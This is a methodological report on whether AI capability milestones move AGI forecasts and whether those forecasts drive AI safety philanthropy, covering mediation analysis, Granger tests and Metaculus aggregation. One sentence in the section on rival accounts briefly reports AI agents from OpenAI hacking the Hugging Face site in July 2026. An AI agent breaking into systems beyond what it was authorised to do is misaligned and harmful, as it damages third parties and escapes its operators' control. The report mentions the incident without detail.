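# Do AGI forecasts link AI milestones to safety funding? How to measure it and what the record shows

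## The forecasts, the milestones and the money

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but many people have forecast a date, and some have done so often enough to leave a record. The forecasting website Metaculus has collected forecasts continuously since 2020, and researchers have surveyed AI scientists several times since 2016. AI safety, the field that tries to reduce severe risks from AI, developed over the same years, funded largely by philanthropy.

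According to one account, these histories are linked because a milestone (a dated public event that shows a new AI capability) changes when people expect AGI to arrive, and that changes how much money goes to AI safety.

### Why expectations might move money

AGI forecasts matter to safety funders because safety research takes years, and so does training the people who do it. A funder who moves their estimate of AGI from 2045 to 2030 has lost most of the period in which a grant could matter. In the discussion of *Broad timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant said the main purpose of forecasting advanced AI is to learn by when AI-related work must have had its impact. A funder who expects AGI sooner might not spend more, though. They could keep the same budget and move it from doctoral scholarships to projects that finish within a year.

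Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, has itself linked AI progress to shorter forecasts and shorter forecasts to its funding work. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its grantmaking in those two fields explained the urgency of its AI work partly by shorter timelines, and attributed those to progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, the revenue growth of AI companies and daily use of AI. But revenue and daily experience build up gradually, so they have no specific date, and people are not always reliable about why they changed their minds.

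A funder's expectations can also change its work before they change its spending. Coefficient Giving staff wrote in a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), that as their timelines shortened they put more effort into finding founders for new organisations. That work takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. They added that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. So even if milestones change forecasts and forecasts change funding, the money may arrive long after the forecast changed.

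### Three rival accounts

Funders may respond directly to headlines. A donor can read about ChatGPT, feel alarmed and give money without holding any view about when AGI will arrive. Incidents can also prompt donations this way. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety lab that Coefficient Giving funds, helped to investigate. An incident like that is a reason to pay safety researchers however far away AGI is.

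Funding may instead follow donors' wealth. Much of the money comes from a few technology fortunes, which can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to AGI forecasts. The clearest example is the FTX Future Fund, a large safety funder that collapsed with its donor's cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out. In the other direction, Coefficient Giving now expects a wave of new donors (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) and gives this as its second reason for expanding. It is also expanding its work on global health and farm animals, which shorter AGI timelines would not by themselves explain. Wealth is hard to rule out as an explanation because AI progress makes the owners of AI companies rich, so one milestone can change both forecasts and fortunes in the same week without either causing the other.

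The last rival explanation is that funding follows plans made before the milestone. Coefficient Giving (2025), in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, says it began funding AI safety in 2015, "seven years before ChatGPT". Its main donors have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, so their giving had to grow at some point whatever happened in AI. Grants can also be spread over several years. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the money that arrives in the third year will reflect a decision made in 2026.

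These accounts can all be partly true. If the chain holds, forecasts are a mediator, meaning that the milestone affects funding at least partly through them. If a rival account holds instead, forecasts may still rise and fall with funding, but only as a proxy, meaning that they move with the variable of interest without being on the causal path.

### Where the forecasts come from

A forecast series is a sequence of dated estimates that answer the same question about AI. These series come from an open platform, expert surveys and internet forums, and they differ in who answers and how often.

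Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and submit a forecast, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains, and nobody stakes money. The site combines the forecasts into a running "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent ones. It scores forecasters once a question has an outcome, but its main AGI questions are still open, so forecasts on them have not yet been scored. The people who forecast AGI overlap with those who fund safety. One of the site's two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk and gives safety grants.

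Expert surveys reach a better-defined group but are run infrequently. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran its large survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put questions to a panel of experts and skilled forecasters every month or so, though not the same questions each time.

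Forum timelines are the least formal forecasts. In 2020 *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, on the discussion site LessWrong, invited readers to post their full probability distributions for human-level AGI. The organisers' follow-up, *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread*, counted fourteen who did. One contributor had written down a forecast a week earlier after reading a Vox article about GPT-3, so even enthusiasts may learn of milestones from the news.

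### Reading a median date

Forecasters usually spread probability over many years rather than naming a single one. The most common summary is the median date, by which the forecaster or group gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened.

In a July 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the community of 1,663 forecasters gave a 25% chance that such a system would arrive by 28 December 2025, a 50% chance by 2 May 2027 (the median) and a 75% chance by 9 May 2030. The first two dates are about 16 months apart, and the last two are three years apart. News that persuaded only the sceptics could bring the later dates forward without moving the median.

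A median date can also move later while the time remaining shrinks. By late October 2026 Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the same question, four months later than the median it showed in July 2025. Over that period, the forecast time remaining fell from nearly two years to about ten months. Someone who looked only at the date would conclude that AGI had receded, even though the forecast left funders much less time.

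### What counts as AGI

The question above, the weak AGI question (number 3479 on Metaculus), opened on 18 January 2020. It concerns "weakly general" AI, which has to pass four tests, including a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for human), a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the general AI question (number 5121), sets harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose the machine, and the assembly of a model car by a robot. It opened on 23 August 2020, after GPT-3 had come out, so it has no forecasts from before that milestone. In late October 2026 its median was 8 November 2030, more than three years later than the weak AGI question's median that day.

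The gaps are even wider in surveys. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Although the two descriptions sound similar, the 50% date in the 2023 survey was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ, but suggest that wording may explain part of the gap.

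For the newer panel, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists then forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it did happen, a median year of 2050.

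Because of that "if", the overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), for someone who holds exactly those numbers. The experts put the conditional 50% mark at 2050 and the 75% mark at 2065, so the ordinary median date falls between the two. The 2050 date is not directly comparable with the Metaculus figure of 2030, because the two forecasts cover different systems, come from different groups of people and use different kinds of median. Readers can still compare how far each series moves, and when.

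### The milestones

| Date | Milestone | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| May to June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | A language model could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no retraining. |
| March to May 2022 | Chinchilla and Gato (DeepMind), PaLM (Google), DALL·E 2 (OpenAI) | In quick succession, large models trained more efficiently, solved multi-step word problems, drew pictures from descriptions and, in Gato's case, played games and moved a robot arm with one network. |
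| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Anyone could hold a useful conversation with a language model, free of charge. |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | A general model could score near the top of professional exams written for people. |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | A model that reasons at length before it answers does much better at mathematics and programming. |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI) | The same method, pushed further, brought very high scores on abstract puzzles that had defeated earlier models. |
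| 20 January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | A Chinese company could roughly match o1 and give the model away. |

The list is useful because it includes both events that surprised specialists and events that surprised everyone else. The models of spring 2022 impressed people who follow AI research but got little mainstream news coverage. ChatGPT reached an enormous audience, though its underlying model was only a modest step beyond what developers could already use. The first kind of event should matter for funding if milestones affect it through forecasts, and the second kind should matter more if they affect it through headlines.

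Several of the milestones could be dated in more than one way. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020 and opened access to the model in June. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but the stock market did not react until a week later. The last three milestones fall within little more than four months, so a slow-moving series cannot separate them. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on 421 respondents who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, so forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement can be compared.

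### Who pays for AI safety

In this report, safety funding means money given for work meant to reduce severe risks from AI. It refers to philanthropic grants unless another source is named. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is by far the largest giver. It expects to commit over $1 billion to the field in 2026. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017, *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving*).

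Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) profiles the others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, founded in 2019, distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of part-time evaluators. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until August 2026, when its parent organisation replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 that has twice changed its name, funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has pooled several donors' money since 2023 to fill urgent gaps. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, pays for academic research, some of it on safety. The Astralis Foundation pools donations for work in Europe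 and Asia. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising its first large set of grants for what it calls AI resilience.

Some of these funders did not exist when GPT-3 came out, so their combined total will rise partly because there are more of them. Some also share donors. Moskovitz's money reaches the field through Coefficient Giving and, since 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He and Tallinn also both back Lightcone Commons, a grant round announced in July 2026. If either man changed his mind, the record could show several funders changing their giving at once.

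## What would show that forecasts carry the effect

If safety funding rises after a milestone, changed forecasts could account for all, part or none of the rise. Mediation analysis is the usual way to estimate how much. *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986) set out what became the traditional version. It takes very little algebra, but its assumptions are hard to meet.

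### Splitting the effect

The simplest version has two linear equations (leaving out the constants):

*M* = *aX* + *e*

*Y* = *c′X* + *bM* + *u*

| Symbol | Meaning here |
|---|---|
| *X* | The milestone: 1 for a period that contains one, 0 for a period that does not |
| *M* | The forecast: how many years earlier the median date became over the period |
| *Y* | The change in safety funding, in millions of dollars |
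| *a* | The number of years by which a milestone brings the median forward |
| *b* | The extra funding for each year the median comes forward, holding the milestone fixed |
| *c′* | The extra funding after a milestone, holding the forecast fixed |
| *e*, *u* | Everything else that moves the forecast (*e*) or funding (*u*) |

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *Y* = *c′X* + *b*(*aX* + *e*) + *u*, which rearranges to *Y* = (*c′* + *ab*)*X* + (*be* + *u*). The total effect of a milestone on funding, *c*, is the coefficient of *X*, so *c* = *c′* + *ab*. Here *ab* is the indirect effect, through the forecast, and *c′* is the direct effect.

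"Direct" is a slightly misleading name, because *c′* includes every route that bypasses the forecast. A milestone might increase funding by making a donor richer or by generating frightening headlines, and both routes would add to *c′*. A large direct effect would therefore be evidence against forecasts carrying the effect, but it wouldn't show that headlines were responsible.

Baron and Kenny proposed three regressions: the forecast on the milestone, funding on the milestone, and funding on both. They looked for the milestone to affect the forecast in the first and funding in the second, and for the forecast to affect funding in the third. They also looked for the milestone's direct effect on funding to be smaller than its total effect. Methodologists have since dropped the requirement for a total effect. Hayes, Allison and Alexander explain in *Errors-in-Variables Regression as a Viable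 Approach to Mediation Analysis* that an indirect effect can exist even when the total is zero. For example, a cheap new model might increase giving by bringing forecasts forward, but also reduce it by lowering the value of the technology shares that donors hold. If these effects cancelled out, funding would stay flat, and anyone who looked only at the total would miss both.

### An invented example

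Suppose, using invented numbers, that a milestone moves the median date 3 years earlier, each year of that shift adds $10 million in funding, and the milestone's total effect on funding is $50 million. The indirect effect is 3 × $10 million = $30 million, and the remaining $20 million is direct.

Now suppose the forecast series is a poor measure of what people believe. Perhaps few forecasters update, or an argument about the question's wording moves the median for a month. If half of the forecast's variation, holding the milestone fixed, is such noise, the estimate of *b* falls from $10 million to $5 million. The researcher would then report an indirect effect of $15 million and a direct effect of $35 million. The total would still be $50 million, because estimating it does not involve the forecast.

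The estimate halves because of how regression finds *b*. It compares periods that are alike in their milestones but differ in their forecasts, and measures how much funding differs between them. If half of those differences are meaningless, funding does not respond to them, and the average response per year is half what it should be. Hayes and Lunney (2025), in *Consequences of and Remedies for Unaccounted-for Random Measurement Error in Mediation Analysis*, give the general formula:

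estimated *b* = true *b* × (*ρ* − *r*²) / (1 − *r*²)

Here *ρ* is the reliability of the forecast series, meaning the share of its variance that reflects real belief, and *r* is the correlation between the milestone and the measured forecast. With a reliability of 0.6 and an *r*² of 0.2, the formula gives 0.4 ÷ 0.8, which is the half in the example. This loss is larger than the 40% expected from reliability alone, because the milestone already explains some of the variance that isn't noise.

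Noise in the forecast series inflates the estimated effect of headlines and every other route from milestones to funding that bypasses forecasts. Researchers rarely correct for this. Hayes, Allison and Alexander found 84 articles with a mediation analysis in the journal *Psychological Science* between 2020 and 2025, and 82 of them made no adjustment. Random errors in the funding totals do less harm because they make the estimates less precise but don't bias them.

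Correcting for measurement error requires an estimate of the mediator's reliability. Baron and Kenny recommend measuring the mediator in at least two ways, and Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions. But the same people answer both, so the two series probably share errors, and close agreement between them would make each look more reliable than it is.

### What else has to be true

Showing that forecasts carry the effect is harder than measuring them, and even a perfect measure would not be enough. In *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010) state the key assumption in two parts. First, the milestone must be as good as random, given what the researcher knows about conditions before it. Second, among periods with the same milestone status and the same prior conditions, the forecast must also be as good as random.

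The first part is fairly plausible over a few weeks. AI companies presumably don't schedule releases around safety grants, so whether a model comes out in the first or third week of September is close to random with respect to funding. The second part is much less plausible, because some of the reasons behind people's forecasts also affect funding.

For example, rising share prices of AI companies could persuade forecasters that AGI is near and also make donors richer. Then *e* and *u* would move together, and the estimate of *b* would be off by their covariance divided by the variance of *e*. Suppose this adds $5 million per year of forecast movement to the true $10 million in the invented example. The researcher would estimate *b* at $15 million and report $45 million as indirect and only $5 million as direct. Noise shrinks the estimated role of forecasts, while a shared cause like this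 one inflates it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Controlling for share prices would help only if the prices date from before the milestone. Imai and colleagues point out that variables the treatment (here, the milestone) may have changed cannot simply be added to the regression as controls. For example, ChatGPT's release partly determined share prices in the week that followed.

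Nobody can test the second part of the assumption with the data at hand. Imai and colleagues recommend asking how badly it would have to fail for the result to disappear. They tried this on a trial that had randomly assigned 1,801 unemployed workers to job-search workshops or a booklet of tips. The workshops appeared to reduce depression very slightly by making people more confident about finding work. That indirect effect vanished if the unexplained parts of confidence and depression had a correlation of only roughly −0.2. In another study the correlation had to reach 0.48. The workshop result was this fragile despite random assignment and a large sample. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) is similarly gloomy about the whole method, concluding that mediation analyses without an experiment are likely to be biased and that even experiments do not remove every threat.

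Baron and Kenny add that the outcome must not cause the mediator, but safety funding might affect forecasts. Safety funders pay for research on AI progress, including Epoch AI's, and forecasters may well read it, so a large grant could change the forecasts that supposedly led to it.

Finally, the sum *c* = *c′* + *ab* depends on the equations being linear. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines the two effects without that restriction. The direct effect is the change in funding if the milestone happens but the forecast stays where it would have been without the milestone. The indirect effect is the change in funding if the milestone doesn't happen but the forecast moves to where the milestone would have put it.

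A funder might give $10 million only if an alarming model comes out and their own estimate of AGI is within ten years. A milestone that brings about both conditions has a total effect of $10 million, but either condition alone would bring in nothing. Both of Pearl's effects are therefore zero, and they don't add up to the total. Real funders may be a little like this, since a headline probably influences someone more if they already suspect that AGI is close.

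### Mediator or proxy

Funders act on their own beliefs about AGI, which they can form without looking at Metaculus, from the same papers and product demonstrations that forecasters see. The equations treat a public forecast series as a possible influence on funding, but it may only track those beliefs.

If the public series is a mediator, the causal diagram is:

milestone → public forecast → funders' beliefs → funding

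If it is a proxy, the diagram splits:

milestone → funders' beliefs → funding

milestone → public forecast

In either diagram, another arrow could run directly from the milestone to funding. The diagrams differ in what would have happened if Metaculus had never existed. Under the first, funders would have missed some of the news, and their giving would have risen less or later. Under the second, they would have given the same amount at the same time, though the forecast could still be an excellent predictor of their giving. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) works through a case of this kind, in which one variable predicts another well but changing the first would not change the second.

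Regression cannot distinguish between these diagrams without data on funders' beliefs. Under the second diagram, the public forecast still moves with funders' beliefs, so *b* comes out positive, *c′* shrinks, and the forecast series passes the test for a mediator. *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* (2001), a paper on psychiatric risk, gives a working rule for identifying proxies. A proxy is, roughly, a variable that is correlated with a stronger predictor and adds nothing to the prediction once that predictor is included. Applying this rule here would require dated records of funders' private beliefs. Even then, according to the same paper, observational data can usually show only consistency with a causal chain.

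Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* that a researcher can recover the indirect effect without seeing the mediator, given two proxies for it that meet certain conditions. At least one proxy must respond to the milestone only through the hidden mediator. Neither Metaculus nor an expert survey, the natural candidates, meets this condition. Metaculus forecasters and surveyed scientists read about new models themselves, so their median estimates would move after a release even if every funder ignored it.

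A better test would use changes in the public series that are unrelated to AI. Suppose a wave of new users with longer timelines joins Metaculus and moves the median two years later, though nobody has changed their mind. Only funders who rely on the site, rather than on their own reading, should respond to this composition effect. Such changes may be too small and brief for grants to reflect, so documents are probably more useful. A grant memo that cites the Metaculus median would be evidence for the first diagram. Coefficient Giving's explanation of its urgency fits the second diagram better, because it attributed its shorter timelines to AI progress and daily use of AI.

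A charity that wants early warning of a rise in funding can use forecasts that are only a good proxy, but someone who hopes to raise funding by improving public forecasts needs them to be a mediator.

### What each account predicts

The explanation that AI milestones change forecasts, which then change safety funding, leads to different predictions from its three rivals. A researcher should write down the predictions of all four before looking at the funding record. In the table, "forecasts" can mean either a public forecast series or funders' own beliefs.

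| Account | Order of events | Size of the response | Forecasts move, few headlines | Many headlines, forecasts stay put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts carry the effect | Milestone, forecast, funding decision | Grows with the number of years the forecast moved | Funding rises | No change |
| Funders respond to headlines | Milestone, news coverage, funding decision | Grows with the amount of coverage | No change | Funding rises |
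| Funding follows donors' wealth | Gains in shares or cryptocurrency, then funding | Grows with the fortune, and other causes gain too | Depends on the donor's assets | Depends on the donor's assets |
| Funding follows earlier plans | Decision before the milestone | Matches the planned schedule | No change | No change |

If forecasts move before funding does, that is only weak evidence that donors responded to the forecasts rather than to the headlines. A Metaculus median can move within hours, while a grant can take months, so forecasts would move first even if every donor acted on the news alone. The order of events is more useful for ruling out grants that were already planned, since a grant approved before a milestone cannot be a response to it. A funding record therefore needs decision dates as well as payment dates.

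The size of the forecast change is a somewhat better test. If forecasts matter, a milestone that moved the median forecast by three years should bring more safety funding than one that moved it by three months, and a release that everybody expected should bring none. But surprising models also tend to get more coverage, so milestones would often rank the same way if headlines drove the funding instead.

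The most informative cases are those where forecasts and headlines disagree. The models released in spring 2022 may be one such case, because they got little mainstream coverage. Suppose forecasts moved sharply that spring. New safety money should then have appeared before ChatGPT came out if forecasts carry the effect, and afterwards if headlines do. ChatGPT's release is the natural comparison. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund complicates both cases, so a researcher should examine each funder separately and exclude that fund.

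A model release that gets heavy coverage but falls short of expectations would be an even clearer test, because the median forecast date for AGI may move later. Donors who respond to headlines should still give more, while donors who follow forecasts should have less reason to hurry. A study of bond yields has already used Metaculus to sort AI releases into good and bad news.

AI milestones could also affect safety funding through forecasts without changing the total, if funders keep their budgets the same and only switch to quicker projects. Annual totals would not show this change, so the record should also include what each grant paid for and how long it lasted.

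### Why a Granger test shows order and not cause

With two series over time, many researchers would try a Granger test, which asks whether the past of one series helps to predict the other. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, describe it as a comparison between two regressions. With a single past period, and *ε* for the prediction error, they would be:

funding this year = *α* × funding last year + *ε*

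funding this year = *α* × funding last year + *β* × forecast last year + *ε*

If the second regression predicts funding better, by more than chance would explain, the forecast "Granger-causes" funding. Despite the name, the test shows only that the forecast helps predict later funding, not that changing the forecast would change funding.

Testing whether past AGI forecasts predict later safety funding can easily give a misleading result. If a milestone shifts Metaculus forecasts the same day and alarms donors who take a year to approve grants, last year's forecast would predict this year's funding even if no donor ever looked at a forecast. The usual form of the test assumes that no hidden variable causes both series, but in this case the milestone causes both. Adding milestones to the regression would help, but AI progress also influences forecasters and donors in ways that no list of milestones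 captures.

The test can even get the direction wrong. Butler and colleagues give a two-equation example in which one series affects the other but not the reverse. Because the second series retains information about the first, its past values can be used to work out the first's value, and the test reports an effect in both directions. Annual data also cannot show whether forecasts or funding changed first if both changed within the same year.

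Trends can also make the test misleading. Safety funding has grown over the years, and anything else that drifted in one direction over the same period will appear to be related to it. The economist Clive Granger, who devised the test, won a Nobel Prize partly for work on this problem. *Clive W.J. Granger*, the Nobel organisation's page about him, explains that methods designed for stable series can give wholly misleading results on series that drift. Using yearly changes instead of levels, as the mediation equations do for *M* and *Y*, reduces the problem but leaves fewer years of data.

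### Too few years and too few milestones

About ten annual funding totals exist, from 2016 to 2025. The weak AGI question opened in January 2020, so only six of those years have a Metaculus forecast. The funding equation has three numbers to estimate (*b*, *c′* and a constant), which leaves three degrees of freedom for testing the estimates. Adding donors' wealth and a time trend leaves one. A Granger test with two past years of each series can't be run, because it has five numbers to estimate and only four usable years.

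Of the six years from 2020 to 2025, only 2021 has no milestone. The estimate of the direct effect would therefore depend on how 2021 differed from the other years, including differences unrelated to milestones. OpenAI also released ChatGPT so late in 2022, and announced o3 so late in 2024, that almost any funding response belongs to the following year. Monthly totals would give more rows of data but no more milestones, and a single large grant can dominate a month.

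The indirect effect is also less certain than either *a* or *b*. Baron and Kenny give its standard error as the square root of *b*²*s*ₐ² + *a*²*s*ᵦ² + *s*ₐ²*s*ᵦ², where *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ are the standard errors of *a* and *b*. In the invented example, *a* might be 3 years with a standard error of 1, and *b* might be $10 million with a standard error of $5 million. Those would be respectable estimates for so little data. The indirect effect of $30 million would then have a standard error of about $19 million and a rough 95% range from −$7 million to $67 million, which includes the possibility that forecasts had no effect.

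Counting milestones instead of years still leaves too few observations for the regression. The list has seven milestones, but funding changes too slowly to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4, or the effect of o1-preview from that of o3 and R1. That leaves four episodes: GPT-3, the models of spring 2022, ChatGPT with GPT-4, and the reasoning models. If each episode were equally likely to favour forecasts or headlines, all four would favour forecasts one time in sixteen (6.25%), which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. A researcher can still learn something from the four episodes by studying each one closely, funder by funder, and checking what the grantmakers wrote at the time.

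## Turning Metaculus AGI questions into a usable series

A close study of the four episodes needs a forecast series that began before each of them and could still change afterwards. Metaculus has several AGI questions, and which milestones a researcher can study depends on which question they use.

### Choosing the question

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the full criteria of the weak AGI question. A single AI system has to:

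- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which checks whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using images of the pages and having seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training;
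- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system also has to be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, so a developer can't just combine four separate programs. Either a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers settles the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

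The general AI question requires the long Turing test and the model car, as well as high scores on exam questions from many fields and on programming problems. Metaculus accepts the same two kinds of evidence here, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts.

Question 384, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), is much older, and forecasters answer it with a probability instead of a date. In its test, three expert interviewers give the same two-hour exam to a machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, and choose questions that favour the students. *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, uses the same test with an earlier deadline.

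A fourth candidate is Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), about a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

| Question | Opened | Forecasters | Type of forecast | Record before GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-machine parity (384) | 1 December 2016 | about 2,800 | Probability before 2040 | Three and a half years |
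| Weak AGI (3479) | 18 January 2020 | about 1,800 | Date | Four months |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 3 May 2020 | 524 | Probability before 2030 | Less than four weeks |
| General AI (5121) | 23 August 2020 | about 1,900 | Date | None |

Question 384 has the longest record, but its community prediction was above 95% in readings from both 2024 and November 2025, so reasoning models could raise it only slightly. Someone who expects parity in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2036 would also both answer close to 100%, so their answers wouldn't show the difference.

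Converting the probabilities to odds helps a little. In *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?*, a forecasting question about question 384, a surprise means that the odds triple within two months. Tripling the odds raises a forecast of 50% (1 to 1) to 75%, but raises one of 96% (24 to 1) only to 98.6%. Evidence of the same strength therefore moves the first forecast by 25 percentage points and the second by less than three. But rounding hides large differences in odds at high probabilities, since a displayed 96% could mean anywhere between 21 and 28 to 1. Metaculus also accepts no forecast above 99.9%.

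The median also hides some disagreement. In a 2024 reading of Anthony's question, the median was 97.5% but the mean was only 83.2%, so some forecasters were still sceptical, and persuading them would barely have moved the median.

The weak AGI question is the best main series because it covers every milestone and has no deadline. The general AI question is a useful check from August 2020 onwards. The Kurzweil–Kapor question is a decent second check, though it concerns only one ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, records that question's forecast rising from 26% in May 2020 to 80% in late October 2024.

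### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

The community prediction uses each person's latest forecast. For a yes/no question, it is a weighted median of the probabilities. For a date question, each person submits a probability distribution, and *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) describes how Metaculus combines these by taking a weighted average. The headline date is the median of the combined distribution.

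Metaculus ranks the forecasts from oldest (1) to newest (*n*) and gives the forecast at rank *k* a weight proportional to *e*^√*k*. Forecasters have a rule of thumb that about √*n* new forecasts will change the community prediction substantially, which would be about 17 for a question with 298 forecasters.

The rule holds up if "substantially" means about 40% of the weight. Replacing the sum of the weights with an integral gives this approximation for the share held by the newest *m* forecasts:

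share = 1 − [(√(*n* − *m*) − 1) / (√*n* − 1)] × *e*^(√(*n* − *m*) − √*n*)

With 298 forecasts, the newest 17 have 41% of the total weight. As the number of forecasts *n* grows, the share of the newest √*n* approaches 1 − *e*^(−1/2), or about 39%.

| Forecasters (*n*) | √*n* | Share held by the newest √*n* | Forecasts needed for half the weight | Forecasts needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 298 | 17 | 41% | about 22 | about 70 |
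| 1,800 | 42 | 40% | about 57 | about 186 |

How long this takes depends on how many people have forecast and how often new forecasts arrive. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, notes that a forecast loses weight when other people forecast after it, not simply because time passes. In spring 2022, when one AGI question had 298 forecasters, it received almost 17 forecasts in a week. At that rate, forecasts made after a milestone would carry 40% of the weight after a week and 90% after about four weeks. With 1,800 forecasters and three forecasts a day, reaching those shares would take two weeks and two months.

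So a median that slides for two months after a release may reflect a single day's news working slowly through the formula. This matters most for o3 and R1, which came out a month apart. Famous releases also bring more visitors, so the series moves faster after them than after a result that only specialists noticed. A researcher with the forecast counts can correct for this by ending each event window (the period over which they measure the change) after a set share of the weight has turned over, instead of after a set number of days.

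Some forecasts only copy the community prediction. According to *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), the scoring rules of the time rewarded people for doing this on questions they knew nothing about, and those who did rarely came back to update their forecasts. Each copy adds new weight to the existing prediction. Metaculus has since changed its scoring, but the 2020 and 2022 episodes happened mostly or entirely under the old rules.

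Metaculus also used to publish a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to forecasters with good track records. It deprecated that forecast in November 2024, so the community prediction is the better choice for a series that has to run to the present. The community prediction leaves out bots by default.

### The median date or the years remaining

The years remaining are the median date minus the date of the reading. Over any period:

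change in years remaining = change in median date − time elapsed

In late October 2025, the Metaculus median was 17 October 2027 for weak AGI and June 2033 for general AI, which left 2.0 and 7.6 years. If neither date had changed over the next year, the time remaining would have fallen to 1.0 and 6.6 years. A funder who believed the forecasts would have lost half of the time they expected to have before weak AGI and 13% of the time before general AI, but a chart of the forecast dates would have been flat for both.

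The forecast date is a better measure of a milestone's effect than the years remaining, which shrink even when nothing happens. Over a 30-day window the difference is only 0.08 years. But safety funding comes in annual totals, and a researcher who compared those with years remaining would count a full year of "shorter timelines" every year even if the forecast date never moved. The years remaining are still worth recording because they limit which projects a funder can expect to finish in time.

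A forecast date that stays the same can also reflect a change in beliefs. In the July 2025 snapshot, the weak AGI forecast put a 25% chance on arrival by 28 December 2025. If no such system existed by that day, a consistent forecaster would drop the 25% and split the remaining 75% in half, so their new median would be the date that used to mark 62.5% (25% plus half of 75%). That date lay between the old median of May 2027 and the old 75% mark of May 2030, probably in 2028. The median would therefore move about a year later just because no such system had arrived. If it stayed at May 2027, something must have made the forecaster more optimistic about AI progress.

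In general, if *F* is the old cumulative distribution and *t* is today, the median with no other news is the date *d* for which *F*(*d*) = (1 + *F*(*t*)) / 2. The crowd doesn't make this correction promptly, because many people leave old forecasts in place. In July 2025 the weak AGI forecast on Metaculus still had 0.1% of its probability on dates before March 2020. That amount is too small to matter, but at each reading a researcher should check how much probability is on past dates and remove it with the same formula.

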